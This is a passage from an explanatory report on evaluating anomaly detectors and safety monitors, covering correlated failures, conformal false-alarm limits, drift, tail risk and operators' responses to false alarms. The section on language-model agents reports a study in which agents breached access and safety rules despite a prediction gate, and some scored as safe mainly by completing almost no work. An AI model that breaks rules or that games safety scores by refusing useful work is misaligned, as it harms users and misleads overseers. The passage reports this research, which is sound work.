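The first term is the product of the two average probabilities, which is correct on its own if the failures are independent. The covariance is positive when inputs that are difficult for the system are also difficult for the monitor.

For example, suppose 5% of a car's images show fog. The object detector fails on 1% of clear images and 41% of foggy ones, an average of 3%. A monitor misses 5% of these failures in clear weather and 60% in fog. Averaged over all images, its miss rate is 7.75%, so its sensitivity appears to be 92%. Multiplying the average failure rate by the average miss rate predicts 2.3 undetected failures per 1,000 images. There are actually 12.8, because most failures happen in fog, where the monitor misses most of them. Overall, it catches only 57% of failures.

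Dario and colleagues saw a similar effect when they added heavy noise to the runway images. The network's error rate rose from 20% to 82%, while the sensitivity of the monitor that tracks its internal activity fell from 20% to 6%. They suggest that this monitor is vulnerable because it depends on the network it checks. The monitor that uses only image properties caught every error, but only because it rejected every image, including the 18% the network got right.

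A separate monitor also did better in an image-classification test by Guerin and colleagues. A monitor that used the classifier's internal features flagged 23% of wrong answers and 23% of right ones, so its alarms gave no information about whether an answer was wrong. A monitor based on a separately trained autoencoder flagged 57% of wrong answers and 45% of right ones, so its alarms were more informative, but it rejected many more correct answers.

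Improving the main system can also make its monitor less useful. Suppose the system makes 100 errors and the monitor catches 80. If retraining removes 60 of the errors that the monitor caught, 40 remain and the monitor catches 20 of them. Its sensitivity has fallen from 80% to 50% although the monitor is unchanged, and 20 errors still go undetected.

The same problem can affect the chemical reactor in the event tree. Suppose half of the shutdown system's failures come from a faulty pressure sensor that the anomaly detector also relies on. The detector then prevents only 0.0004 ruptures a year instead of 0.0008, so it breaks even at 0.4 spurious trips a year instead of 0.8. If it catches 80% of overpressures when the sensor works, its overall sensitivity falls only to 79.6%, because the sensor rarely fails.

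## What tests of detectors show about their error rates

The example plant's detector is assumed to have a sensitivity of 90% and a false positive rate of 1%. For a real detector, engineers have to measure these rates. They estimate sensitivity by feeding the detector known anomalies and counting how many trigger an alarm, and the false positive rate by running it on normal data. The base rate has to come from the plant's own records, because researchers choose how many anomalies to put in a test. Wheat and colleagues list public industrial datasets in which the share of faulty cases ranges from 0.6% to 50%.

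### The NRC pump tests

Villarreal and colleagues tested their pump monitor on 27 simulated one-hour runs. In every run, one of the two recirculation pumps ran away or lost its upper or lower seal, at a severity between 0.1% and 50%. In one run, a seal failure appeared and disappeared several times, and was more severe each time.

The monitor detected the malfunction in all 27 runs, and the second network identified it correctly every time. Detection took 7.4 seconds on average and 42.5 seconds at the 95th percentile. The researchers set the threshold at double the highest normal error but give no false positive rate for it. Their four hours of normal data were too little to estimate one precisely. Even four hours without a false alarm would be consistent, at 95% confidence, with as many as 17 false alarms a day.

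The team then simulated a leak in a heat exchanger tube, a malfunction that was not in the original plan. The detector could not tell the leak from normal operation, apparently because such a leak does not show up in the seven signals it monitors. A new version of the second network, trained to recognise the leak as a seventh malfunction, performed worse than the original.

Catching 27 out of 27 malfunctions implies a sensitivity of at least 87%, but only for malfunctions like the ones in the test. The monitor's sensitivity to tube leaks is close to zero. The detector in the example plant would stop being worthwhile if its sensors could not register about 22% of anomalies, because its overall sensitivity would fall from 90% to the break-even value of 70%. The simulator also supplied clean data and started each malfunction instantly. Villarreal and colleagues say they do not know how the monitor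 would perform on data from a real plant.

### How many anomalies a test needs

Suppose the example plant's engineers test their detector on ten real anomalies and it catches nine. The obvious estimate of its sensitivity is 90%, but a worse detector could have been lucky. The usual 95% interval leaves out any true sensitivity that would make a result this high, or this low, less than 2.5% likely. Its lower end $s_L$ therefore solves

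$$10\,s_L^{9}(1-s_L) + s_L^{10} = 0.025,$$

which gives about 55%. The upper end is 99.7%. Risk breaks even at a sensitivity of about 70%, so the test cannot settle whether the detector helps.

| Anomalies caught | 95% interval for sensitivity | Net effect at the two ends | Time to collect the anomalies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 of 10 | 55% to 99.7% | +3.4 to −7.2 | 5 years |
| 18 of 20 | 68% to 98.8% | +0.4 to −6.9 | 10 years |
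| 27 of 30 | 73% to 97.9% | −0.9 to −6.7 | 15 years |

The plant has only two anomalies a year, so it would need about 15 years of data to show that the detector reduces risk, even if every other input were known exactly. Data from normal hours is much easier to collect. In three months the detector would raise about 22 false alarms, which would put the false positive rate between 0.6% and 1.5%, with the upper end just below the break-even value of 1.55%.

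Engineers can shorten the wait for anomalies by simulating faults, damaging equipment on purpose or pooling records from similar plants. Each method assumes that the anomalies it supplies resemble the plant's own. Wheat and colleagues warn that some defects are difficult to replicate, so artificial ones cannot fully replace real ones.

### Choosing a detector with few examples of faults

A shortage of faults also makes it harder to choose between detectors. Wheat and colleagues compared 14 of them on artificial data. They knew the exact distributions of normal and faulty cases, so they could calculate the best possible result. At a false positive rate of 1%, even the best possible detector would miss 7.4% of faults in the easier problem, which had two measured features, and 15% in the harder one, which had ten.

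The best method depended mainly on how many faulty examples were available for training. With fewer than about 20, the best methods learned only from normal data and scored each new case by its distance from its neighbours or by how isolated it was. Methods that also learned from the faults began to do better somewhere between 20 and 50 faulty examples. Adding more normal examples made little difference.

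In practice, engineers have to pick a detector using the data they already have. Wheat and colleagues simulated this with five-fold cross-validation, which trains a detector on four-fifths of the data, checks it on the remaining fifth, and repeats this until every fifth has been used for checking. They then tested the detector that scored best in these checks on about 41,000 new cases. With 1,000 training examples, five of them faulty, each check contained only one fault. In the two-feature problem, the chosen detector's AUC on the new cases was anywhere from 48 points lower to 2 points higher than in the checks. With 10,000 examples and 50 faults, the range narrowed to between 4 points lower and 1 point higher.

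Much of this drop comes from selecting the detector with the best score. When 14 detectors are compared on a handful of faults, the best score is partly luck and is likely to fall on new data. The checks predicted miss rates even less reliably than they predicted AUC, and the four-term sum requires the miss rate.

### Detection at a fixed alarm budget

A plant can limit false alarms to the number its staff can handle, then measure how much a detector catches within that limit. *Adversarial Process Disturbances at a Deployable Alarm Budget* (Blakely, 2026) compared 11 detectors this way. Each made up to one decision every 30 seconds, or 2,880 a day, so a false positive rate of 0.1% means about three false alarms a day and a rate of 1% means about 29. Blakely chose 0.1% as the main limit before seeing any results.

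At the example plant, even three false alarms a day would outweigh the detector's benefit if each did the usual 0.1 units of harm. The plant breaks even at 136 false alarms a year, and three a day would come to more than 1,000.

Blakely tested the detectors on a widely used simulation of a chemical plant and on records from a real test loop that circulates liquid sodium, adding artificial disturbances to normal data in both cases. The classical detectors used older statistical and machine-learning methods, and the neural ones were an autoencoder and an LSTM forecaster. For each of the seven disturbances used in both tests, the table shows the best classical and best neural result, measured as the share of disturbed readings flagged within the 0.1% budget.

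| Disturbance | Classical, simulator | Classical, real plant | Neural, simulator | Neural, real plant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oscillating flow | 100% | 6% | 34% | 1% |
| Small changes to settings | 100% | 100% | 1% | 12% |
| Unstable control loop | 100% | 100% | 90% | 1% |
| Related readings shifted together | 100% | 100% | 41% | 2% |
| Less precise sensors | 100% | 100% | 79% | 0% |
| Old readings replayed | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
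| Drifting sensors | 100% | 100% | 100% | 10% |

The neural detectors flagged at least 90% of readings for two disturbances on the simulator but never more than 12% on the real plant. The classical group's performance declined less, although its result for oscillating flow fell from 100% to 6%. Using the simulator's sensitivities in the four-term sum would have badly overestimated the benefit of a neural detector at the real plant.

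These percentages are shares of readings, while the sum counts anomalies. An hour-long disturbance would cover 120 readings, so a detector that flagged 6% of them would flag about seven, and staff might well notice. The sodium loop and the chemical plant are also different processes, so the comparison cannot show how much of the gap comes from simulation itself. Blakely set the thresholds on the detectors' training data, which may have understated the false positive rates. The sodium loop ran steadily almost all the time, and Blakely expects neural detectors to do relatively better at plants that often start up, shut down or change mode.

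The ranking of the detectors carried over between the two sites somewhat better than their detection rates did. At the 0.1% budget, about 22% of detector pairs switched order. Blakely describes the association as positive but not statistically significant, since it weakened under other ways of combining the results.

One classical detector failed on frozen sensors because it looked for rapid changes in the readings. When a disturbance froze a sensor at a false value, the reading became steadier than normal, so the detector ranked it as less suspicious than healthy data. A detector that compared readings with their usual levels separated the same frozen readings from normal ones perfectly. Averaging the results over all the disturbances would hide this failure, and a plant that already had a detector of rapid changes would gain little by adding another of the same kind.

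### Guaranteeing a false alarm rate

Conformal prediction is a way of setting a threshold so that the false positive rate stays below a chosen limit $\alpha$. The engineer first collects scores from $n$ normal readings that the detector did not see in training. Each new reading with score $s_{\text{new}}$ then gets a p-value,

$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of collected scores} \ge s_{\text{new}}}{n+1},$$

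and the detector raises an alarm if $p \le \alpha$. With 999 collected scores and a limit of 1%, it alarms when the new score is among the ten highest of the 1,000. If the new reading is normal and nothing about the plant has changed, its score is equally likely to take any place in the ranking, so the chance of a false alarm is 10 in 1,000. As *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (2026) notes, the guarantee is largely independent of the model that produces the scores.

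Yuan and Zhang (2025), in *Trustworthy Anomaly Detection for Industrial Control Systems via Conformal Deep Autoencoder*, combined a conformal method with an autoencoder. They report that the detector found both accidental faults and attacks in a public dataset while limiting false alarms.

Even a low guaranteed false-alarm rate can produce many false alarms when readings are frequent. *Spatio-Temporal Attention Graph Neural Network* (2026) uses a false-alarm limit of 0.1% for readings taken every ten seconds, which allows about one false alarm every three hours.

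The basic guarantee also holds only on average over the sets of normal readings an engineer might have collected, so a particular plant's false positive rate may exceed the limit. If many copies of the example plant each collected 999 independent normal hours and set the limit at 1%, about one in twenty would have an actual false positive rate above the break-even value of 1.55%. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) describes a stricter version that keeps the rate below the limit for, say, 95% of the possible sets of readings. This version needs a more cautious threshold and usually more data.

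Neither version of the guarantee limits the rate of misses, so a detector that gave every reading a random score would meet it and still be useless. Schirmer and colleagues tested monitors that watch a language model's output for errors and harmful content. False alarms mostly stayed within the chosen limit, but sensitivity depended heavily on the quality of the score. With the false-alarm limit near 30%, a monitor that used a separate checking model caught more than 90% of wrong solutions to maths problems. A monitor that needed less computation, using the language model's confidence in its own words, caught about half.

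The same method can limit misses if the engineer has examples of faults. Guaranteeing a miss rate of at most 10% takes at least nine examples, and with exactly nine, the engineer has to set the threshold at the lowest score among them. If the fault with that score looked almost normal, the detector will also flag a large share of normal readings. *Trustworthy Abnormality Detection from Welding Images Through Class-Conditional Conformal Learning* combines conformal methods with a calculation that minimises expected cost, for factories where a missed defect costs far more than a false alarm.

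### When normal data drift

The guarantee holds only if new normal readings behave like the ones the engineer collected. Pumps wear, seasons change and staff replace sensors, so this assumption becomes less accurate over time. Suppose the scores of normal hours in the example plant follow a bell curve, with the threshold at the 99th percentile. If the curve moves up by only 0.17 standard deviations, the false positive rate reaches 1.55% and the detector no longer reduces risk. If it moves up by half a standard deviation, the rate rises to 3.4% and the yearly harm to about 36 units, compared with 20 without the detector.

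Yuan and Zhang adjust the threshold over time to follow such changes. They describe the improvement as empirical, so the adjustment does not restore the original guarantee. *Adaptive Conformal Anomaly Detection with Time Series Foundation Models for Signal Monitoring* (2026) instead gives the collected scores different weights so that the threshold can follow shifts in the data. Any method of this kind has to distinguish harmless change from a slowly developing fault, such as a slow leak, because a threshold that follows every gradual change will also adjust to the fault.

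Drift can also change the base rate. *Probabilistic Runtime Verification, Evaluation and Risk Assessment of Visual Deep Learning Systems* (2025) proposes estimating the base rate while the system runs. It uses a detector of unfamiliar images and a model of that detector's errors to estimate the current probability that conditions have changed. An event tree then converts this probability into the expected accuracy of the main network.

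### One serious failure over many uses

Even an accurate average can mislead when failures are rare and severe. Vasiliuk (2025), in *On Risk Assessment for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, argues that risk depends on how many cases a model processes as well as on how often unfamiliar ones occur, and proposes estimating the worst harm to expect in a given number of cases. If each use has a probability $p$ of serious failure, the chance of at least one in $n$ independent uses is

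$$1-(1-p)^n.$$

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) uses a formula of the same form to predict whether a language model will receive at least one especially risky query.

Suppose one miss in 1,000 at the example plant is a disaster that does 14,000 units of harm, and the other misses do none. With 0.2 misses a year, one plant has a 0.4% chance of a disaster in 20 years. If 500 plants install the same detector, the chance that at least one has a disaster in that time is 86%, although the average harm per plant is unchanged.

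The risk without the detector also grows with the number of plants, so this does not by itself count against the detector. If one in 1,000 unprotected anomalies were equally disastrous, the expected number of disasters at the 500 plants over 20 years would be 20 without the detector and two with it. Vasiliuk also finds that in common image-recognition benchmarks, a model's ordinary errors on familiar images often account for most of the risk, so improving the model may reduce risk more than adding a better detector.

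Tests are likely to miss rare failures altogether. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) gives the approximate chance that a failure with frequency $\epsilon$ never appears in $m$ test cases but occurs at least once in $N$ later uses:

$$e^{-m\epsilon}\,(1-e^{-N\epsilon}).$$

If a detector fails seriously in one hour out of 10,000, and engineers test it for 1,000 hours before running it continuously for five years, there is an 89% chance that it will have no serious failures during the test and at least one afterwards.

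### Does a better predictor make an agent safer?

All of these tests measure the detector, but the four-term sum depends on what happens after it responds. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, measured both for language-model agents, which carry out tasks through a series of actions. Before an agent acts, a second model, called a world model, predicts the consequences and whether the action would break a safety rule. The world model flags danger rather than unusual data, but its warnings have the same four outcomes as a detector's alarms.

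The experiment compared three arrangements. In the first, the agent had no predictions. In the second, it could ask for a prediction and was free to ignore it. In the third, a gate checked each eligible action and blocked it if the predicted risk was too high, and the agent then had to propose another. Four models served as agents, and the model acting as the agent usually made the predictions too. The agents worked on office tasks with rules about access and private data, and on simulated household tasks.

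For office tasks, Zhao and colleagues scored how well the agent kept to the rules and how much of the task it completed, each out of 100. For household tasks, one measure was the percentage of runs in which the agent finished the job and passed every safety check. Each cell below gives the results with no prediction, optional predictions and the gate, in that order.

| Agent | Office: safety | Office: completion | Household: safe success (%) |
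|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.8 / 73.4 / 85.1 | 83.6 / 84.4 / 82.4 | 23.0 / 24.2 / 22.4 |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 69.5 / 70.1 / 72.2 | 88.1 / 88.2 / 88.2 | 20.4 / 20.0 / 33.0 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.4 / 62.5 / 74.5 | 85.7 / 84.2 / 77.3 | 28.3 / 28.9 / 21.2 |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 72.5 / 75.1 / 78.3 | 89.8 / 83.3 / 85.2 | 27.5 / 22.0 / 26.0 |

The gate improved office safety for all four agents, by 3 to 10 points, but lowered task completion for three of them. In household tasks it helped only Gemini. It also made the models process about six times as much text in office tasks and three times as much in household tasks. Optional predictions had small and inconsistent effects.

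Some of the smaller differences are probably noise. GPT-5.6-Terra never requested a prediction in the household tasks, yet its safe success was 5.5 points lower when predictions were available. Three runs of Qwen without predictions scored between 76.8 and 78.8 on office safety.

Zhao and colleagues tested seven models as predictors on recorded runs. Overall accuracy was often fairly high because most actions were harmless, but many predictors missed a large share of the risky ones. Several did noticeably worse when judging actions further ahead.

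To test whether better predictions would help, the researchers ran each proposed action in a separate copy of the environment and gave the gate and the agent the actual result instead of a prediction. Qwen's office safety score was 84.7, almost the same as the 85.1 it had with ordinary predictions, and GLM's was also nearly unchanged. Of the three agents, only Gemini became clearly safer. Its score rose from 72.2 to 82.4, and it completed slightly more of its tasks.

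Zhao and colleagues also tested worse predictions by replacing the explanations with unrelated text. Qwen's safety score rose from 85.1 to 88.6, while its task completion fell from 82.4 to 71.9. With Gemini, both scores fell. The researchers take the Qwen result as evidence that safety gains can persist without informative explanations. But the gate still had the original judgement of whether each action was risky, so it could use that to block the risky ones.

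Reversing the predictions meant that the gate tended to block safe actions and allow risky ones. Qwen then got its highest safety score, 90.1, but completed only 13.7% of the work. Gemini got a perfect safety score of 100 and completed 4.7%. An agent that does almost nothing breaks few rules, so ranking predictors by safety score alone can favour one that is systematically wrong.

Prediction quality did not match final safety, partly because each trial covered only one action and an agent could still break a rule later. Agents also treated a favourable prediction as confirmation of what they already planned to do. In one office task, the world model predicted no problem with a compliance report, the agent filed it, and the benchmark recorded a breach of an access rule.

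In a household task, the gate stopped an agent from pouring water beside a live power strip and returned advice to switch the strip off first. The strip had no working switch in the simulation, so the attempt failed and the agent proposed pouring again. This time the world model put the risk at 0.45, below the blocking threshold of 0.7, even though its output still described the strip as live. The gate let the agent pour, and the run failed its safety check.

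## Experiments on how people respond to false alarms and misses

In the example plant, a true alarm prevents harm only if staff act on it, and a miss adds harm only if staff had relaxed because the detector was silent. Psychologists have measured both reactions in the laboratory, usually by giving people an imperfect alarm and a second task that competes for their attention.

### Compliance and reliance

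Joachim Meyer distinguished compliance from reliance in papers published in 2001 and 2004. *Measures of reliance and compliance in aided visual scanning*, by Meyer, Wiczorek and Günzler, defines compliance as the tendency to act when an alarm calls for action, and reliance as the tendency to refrain from acting as long as there is no alarm. An operator with full compliance acts on every alarm, while an operator with full reliance never looks at the gauges until an alarm sounds.

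A perfectly rational operator would decide whether to respond to an alarm based on the detector's precision, which false alarms reduce. The operator would decide whether to relax during silence based on the share of silences that are correct, which misses reduce. False alarms should therefore weaken only compliance with alarms, which is the cry-wolf effect, and misses should weaken only reliance on silence.

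People roughly follow this pattern. *Navigating Imperfect Automation* (Schuler, 2024) pooled 22 studies in which people did two tasks at once. For every 10-percentage-point rise in precision (the share of alarms that were correct), the share of alarms people obeyed without checking rose by about 7 points. For every 10-point rise in the share of silences that were correct, the share they accepted without checking rose by about 9 points.

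Jackson, Sato and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern in *Automation error bias, trust, and dependence behaviors*, a study of 68 people who monitored simulated drones with a collision-avoidance aid. Compliance was higher when the aid tended to miss conflicts, and reliance was higher when it tended to give false alarms.

### Evidence that false alarms damage both

Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006) made the best-known challenge to this neat division in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, a technical report they published as a journal article the following year. They asked 32 students to keep a drifting target centred with a joystick while watching a gauge that was deliberately hard to read, and to press a key when the gauge left its safe range. Each student did 80 trials of 30 seconds, and the gauge left its safe range in half of them.

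One group worked without help and the others had a spoken alarm. Two of the alarms were right in only 60% of trials. One of these caught all 40 failures but gave 32 false alarms, and the other gave no false alarms but missed 32 failures. The researchers told the students which kind of error to expect. In the table, the detection score is *d*′, a standard measure of how well someone tells real failures from normal operation.

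| Alarm | Detection score | Response time, all failures | Response time after a true alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.03 | 0.82 s | – |
| Perfect | 3.20 | 0.42 s | 0.41 s |
| 32 false alarms | 2.04 | 1.91 s | 1.69 s |
| 32 misses | 2.61 | 0.88 s | 0.37 s |

Misses did not reduce compliance, as students responded to the miss-prone alarm as fast as they did to the perfect one when it sounded. False alarms made them about four times slower, apparently because they worked out the gauge reading before pressing the key. They still agreed with 93% of the true alarms, but also with 35% of the false ones.

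Students whose alarm gave false alarms did surprisingly poorly on the joystick task, even before any alarm or failure. Their average tracking error in that period was 243, compared with roughly 100 to 130 for students with a perfect alarm or none. Their alarm never missed a failure, so they could have ignored the gauge until the alarm sounded, but they were evidently watching the gauge anyway. The miss-prone alarm also hurt tracking, with an average error of 182, and the difference between the two imperfect alarms was not statistically significant.

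Dixon and colleagues suggest several reasons. One is that false alarms may lower people's trust in the whole system, because a false alarm is obvious at once while a miss may go unnoticed until the end of the trial. Another is that students may have kept watching the gauge so that they could judge the next alarm quickly. Jackson and colleagues made the two errors equally noticeable, and trust then fell by similar amounts, which fits the first explanation.

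The experiment had only about eight students in each group, and other researchers have not always found the spillover. Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014), in *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms*, saw no clear sign of it in four experiments with 256 participants, although they did not design the experiments to look for it.

Plant staff who no longer trust a detector's silence keep checking the gauges, so they notice more of the anomalies it misses. Students with the miss-prone alarm accepted its silence in only 5% of the failures it missed. But this vigilance made their tracking worse, and it would take plant staff away from other work.

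### The 70% figure

In 2007, Wickens and Dixon tried to find out how reliable an aid has to be before it is better than no aid. "Reliability" in this literature means the share of all decisions that are correct. They scored each of 35 comparisons from 16 studies as 1 if people did significantly better with the aid than without it, −1 if they did significantly worse, and 0 if the difference was not significant. A few results scored 2 or −2. A straight line fitted to the scores crossed zero at a reliability of 70%, with a 95% confidence interval from 63% to 77%. Below that point, an aid was more likely to hurt performance than to improve it.

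Rein, Masalonis and colleagues (2012), in *Separation Management*, repeated the analysis for the US Federal Aviation Administration, which wanted a minimum standard for software that predicts conflicts between aircraft. They dropped seven of the studies, mostly because they lacked a proper comparison with unaided work, and added three others. They also replaced the scores with effect sizes, because statistical significance depends on the size of the study as well as the size of the effect. Their line crossed zero at 65%, close to the original figure, but the confidence interval ran from 39% to 72%.

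The evidence is weaker than even that interval suggests. Only two of the 12 studies, one of them the joystick experiment, found any harm from an aid, and both came from one research group using similar tasks. Without those two studies, Rein and colleagues could not have calculated a crossing point.

They also found no reliable link between precision and performance. In a driving study on their list, a warning with no misses and 56% precision clearly helped experienced drivers. The false-alarm-prone alarm in the joystick experiment also had no misses and 56% precision, but it made the students perform much worse. The drivers had only one task, which may explain some of the difference. In a visual search study, an aid improved performance although only 23% of its alarms were correct.

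A 70% rule would be useless in the example plant, where normal hours are so common that even the 2% detector, which raises risk, is 98% accurate. Rein and colleagues had the same problem with their own software, which passed the 65% mark when they counted all the aircraft pairs it had correctly left alone but failed when they counted none of them.

Laboratory findings show that people can do worse with an aid than without one, even when they are free to ignore it. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences* notes that people may keep relying on an aid after its reliability drops below about 75%, even if they would do better without it. In *Ironic efficiency in automation-aided signal detection*, Bartlett and McCarley found that aids with 85% and 96% reliability improved detection, but they also cite recent studies in which people with an aid fell well short of the best possible result.

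### How often people respond to unreliable alarms

*Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability* (Bliss, Gilson and Deaton, 1995) is an early study of the cry-wolf effect. It interrupted 138 students during a demanding task with alarms, of which 25%, 50% or 75% were true, depending on the student. About 90% of the students matched their response rate to the alarms' reliability, so those whose alarms were true 25% of the time responded to about 25% of them. The other 10% responded to nearly all the alarms or nearly none.

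Probability matching is a poor strategy if people cannot tell true alarms from false ones. Suppose 75% of alarms are true. Someone who responds to a random 75% of them makes the right choice 0.75² + 0.25² = 62.5% of the time, while someone who responds to every alarm is right 75% of the time. When only 25% are true, matching again gives 62.5%, and ignoring every alarm gives 75%. This comparison treats responding to a false alarm and ignoring a true one as equally bad.

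Manzey and colleagues tested a wider range. In their first experiment, 56 students ran a simulated chemical plant in which an alarm flagged faulty containers of product. The alarm always had a sensitivity of 80% and a false positive rate of 40%. The researchers varied how many containers were faulty to produce precisions of 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%. The students could not check an alarm before responding.

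At 70% and 90% precision, the students responded to almost every alarm. At 10% precision, they responded to only about 16% of alarms after some practice. The average response rates resembled probability matching, but individual students behaved quite differently from one another. Of the 35 students whose alarms were right half the time or less, 16 ignored more than 90% of alarms, another 16 responded to some and ignored others, and three responded to nearly all.

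### Partial response in the example plant

These response rates can go straight into the earlier formula for the plant's yearly harm when staff act on a share $r$ of the 1% detector's alarms without knowing which are real. Acting on all the true alarms prevents 21.6 units, and acting on all the false ones adds 8.76, so

$$R = 28 - 21.6\,r + 8.76\,r \approx 28 - 12.8\,r.$$

| Share of alarms staff act on | Why this share | Harm per year |
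|---|---|---|
| 100% | Full compliance | 15.2 |
| 62% | Break-even with no detector | 20.0 |
| 30% | Strong cry-wolf effect | 24.1 |
| 16% | Rate among Manzey and colleagues' students at 10% precision | 25.9 |
| 2% | Matching the plant detector's precision | 27.7 |

Every row describes the same detector, but staff who responded to only 2% of its alarms, to match its 2% precision, would lose nearly all of its potential benefit.

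The formula assumes that staff who have stopped trusting alarms still take silence to mean that nothing is wrong. If distrust made them resume all their old checks, the harm could not rise above the baseline, so the spillover that Dixon and colleagues reported could protect the plant.

The students in Manzey and colleagues' first experiment showed the more dangerous combination. When the alarm system was right in at least 86% of the cases where it stayed silent, all of them left those cases alone, even in the group where nine alarms in ten were false. The plant detector is right more than 99.99% of the time when it stays silent, so staff have good reason to rely on it instead of going back to their old checks.

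### Why air traffic controllers did not seem to cry wolf

Investigators have partly blamed the cry-wolf effect for some aircraft collisions. Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009) looked for the effect among working controllers in *False alerts in air traffic control conflict alerting system*, using radar records around 495 conflict alerts in the United States. These alerts warn controllers that two aircraft may soon come too close. Of the 495 alerts, 45% were false, and the share ranged from 28% to 58% between control centres.

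Controllers at the centres worst affected by false alerts did not miss more true alerts or react to them later, as would be expected if false alerts had taught them to ignore the system. They did leave more alerts unanswered, but Wickens and colleagues found no evidence that these were true alerts. Controllers had often redirected the aircraft before the alert appeared. *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control* (Wickens, Rice and colleagues, 2009), a conference paper on five centres, reached the same conclusion.

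Controllers can see the aircraft on the radar screen, so they can judge whether an alert matters. A low overall response rate is therefore weak evidence about safety, because controllers may be ignoring only the alerts that need no action.

The finding may not extend to alarms that are false much more often. More than half of the alerts in the study were true, compared with one in 50 in the example plant. *The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers' situation awareness* (2024) reports that experts classified 313 of 315 conflict alerts in one West African airspace as false. Controllers there may not treat alerts as the American controllers did.

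Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai (2008), in *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments*, estimated that 62% of conflict alerts in US en route centres were nuisances. They based this partly on whether controllers responded, so a true alert that a controller ignored out of distrust could have been counted as a nuisance. Such miscounting would hide the effect that Wickens and colleagues were looking for.

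### Raw data, workload and stakes

Manzey and colleagues tested the effect of raw data directly in their second experiment, in which 80 other students did the same work but could check an alarm against an image of the container. Each check took about eight seconds. The cry-wolf effect almost disappeared. Even when nine alarms in ten were false, no student ignored more than 90% of them. Most students checked nearly every alarm, and 98% of their decisions after alarms were correct.

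In a third experiment, a check took about 14 seconds, and the students still made most of the checks. But when precision was 50% or less, students who could check alarms completed about 19% less of their other task than those who could not.

The cry-wolf effect returned in the fourth experiment, which gave students an additional task. At 10% precision, they again ignored most alarms. When the share of correct silences fell from 98% to 93%, these busier students also checked only about 9% of silent cases, while students with the lighter workload began checking about 40%. Operators at a short-staffed plant could therefore ignore more true alarms and catch fewer misses.

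If staff can check alarms, the plant needs two response rates instead of one. With $r_T$ for the share of true alarms they act on and $r_F$ for the share of false ones,

$$R = 28 - 21.6\,r_T + 8.76\,r_F.$$

In the joystick experiment, students whose alarm was prone to false alarms acted on 93% of true alarms and 35% of false ones. At the plant, these rates would give a yearly harm of 11.0 units, not counting harm from checking the alarms, compared with 15.2 if staff acted on every alarm. With about 89 alarms to check a year, the detector would still lower risk as long as each check did less than about 0.1 units of harm. If staff could dismiss every false alarm without causing any harm, the detector would lower risk as long as they acted on more than 37% of the true ones.

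How people respond to alarms also depends on the stakes. Manzey and colleagues deducted two points for a wrong decision of either kind, so it made financial sense for the students to ignore an alarm that was usually false. In the example plant, a missed anomaly does 140 times as much harm as a false alarm, and responding is worthwhile even at a precision of 1.2%. People who know that a miss could be disastrous may respond more often than the students did. In *Asymmetric effects of false positive and false negative indications*, Wiczorek and Meyer varied how risky the situation seemed. When the risk seemed high, people whose alarm was prone to false alarms re-checked more often after both alarms and silences.

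Manzey and colleagues recommend ordering staff to respond to every alarm when they cannot check alarms and misses are much worse than false alarms. Pilots must do this with the collision warnings described earlier. At the plant, such an order would lower risk with the 1% detector but raise it with the 2% one, so managers would need to know the false positive rate before issuing it.

### Airport screeners and drivers

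In *Effects of false alarms and miscues of decision support systems*, Huegli, Chavaillaz and colleagues (2025) tested 112 professional airport screeners and analysed the results of 99. Each screener inspected 534 X-ray images of bags with help from a simulated explosives detector, which drew a red frame around anything suspicious. The detector flagged 75% of the bombs and had a false positive rate of 7%. Of its 80 alarms, 60% were correct.

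One group saw false alarms only on harmless bags, another saw them only on bags that contained a gun or a knife somewhere outside the frame, and a third saw a mixture. Screeners missed more knives when the frame was in the wrong place. Huegli and colleagues had expected this because a conspicuous frame draws attention away from the rest of the image.

This is an induced risk that ordinary error counts would not show. The detector was meant to find explosives, so a frame on a bag with a knife counts as a false positive, but the harm here is an overlooked weapon rather than a wasted search. That harm depends on the response to the alarm. If a second screener searched by hand every bag that set off an alarm, the misplaced frame might lead to the knife. Huegli and colleagues suggest either automatic referral of this kind or clearer instructions. Since every group had the detector, the experiment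 could not show whether screeners would have done better without it.

A warning can also come at the wrong time. Song and Wolfe (2026), in *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?*, showed dashcam videos to 46 drivers aged 18 to 25 and asked them whether a hazard was on the left or the right. Beeps sounded at points from half a second before the hazard began to a tenth of a second after it. Drivers responded faster with even the late beeps than with no warning. They responded an average of 77 milliseconds after the hazard began with the earliest beeps, compared with 289 milliseconds when the beep and the hazard began together. Accuracy fell by about three percentage points with the earliest beeps.

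Every video in that experiment contained a hazard, so the drivers never heard a false alarm. But Song and Wolfe cite simulator studies in which warnings with a false alarm rate above 20% still shortened drivers' braking times.

### From students to trained operators

Most of these experiments used students, who had no career or colleagues at risk. Some researchers recruit people with more relevant knowledge. *Managing the unexpected* (2025) describes an experiment in a simulated control room with four groups of 23 participants, where one group had an AI decision aid. The participants had training in chemical engineering, but their average age was 25 and only some knew how control rooms operate.

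Trained staff may react differently from students to the same kind of error. In the one study of certified air traffic controllers on Rein and colleagues' list, an aid with some false alarms and no misses improved performance, while one with misses and no false alarms made almost no difference. Dixon and colleagues' students did worse with a false-alarm-prone aid than with a miss-prone one, although their false-alarm-prone aid was also much less accurate than the controllers'.

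Errors also come much faster in laboratory sessions than at work. The students in the joystick experiment met 40 failures in 40 minutes, which would take 20 years at the example plant. Those with the miss-prone alarm experienced 32 misses, which would take 160 years at the plant. A green or red flash after each trial showed the students whether they had been right, whereas plant staff may never learn whether an alarm they dismissed was real. Staff reliance on the detector's silence therefore has to come mostly from training, the detector's reputation and what managers tell them.

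The same problem makes it harder for them to notice that a detector has got worse. *Psychometric Characterization of Silent Reliability Degradation Detection in Automated Decision Aids* describes an experiment in which 60 people had up to 100 trials to spot an unannounced drop of 5 or 10 percentage points in an aid's reliability. The plant's detector would take more than a year to produce 100 alarms.

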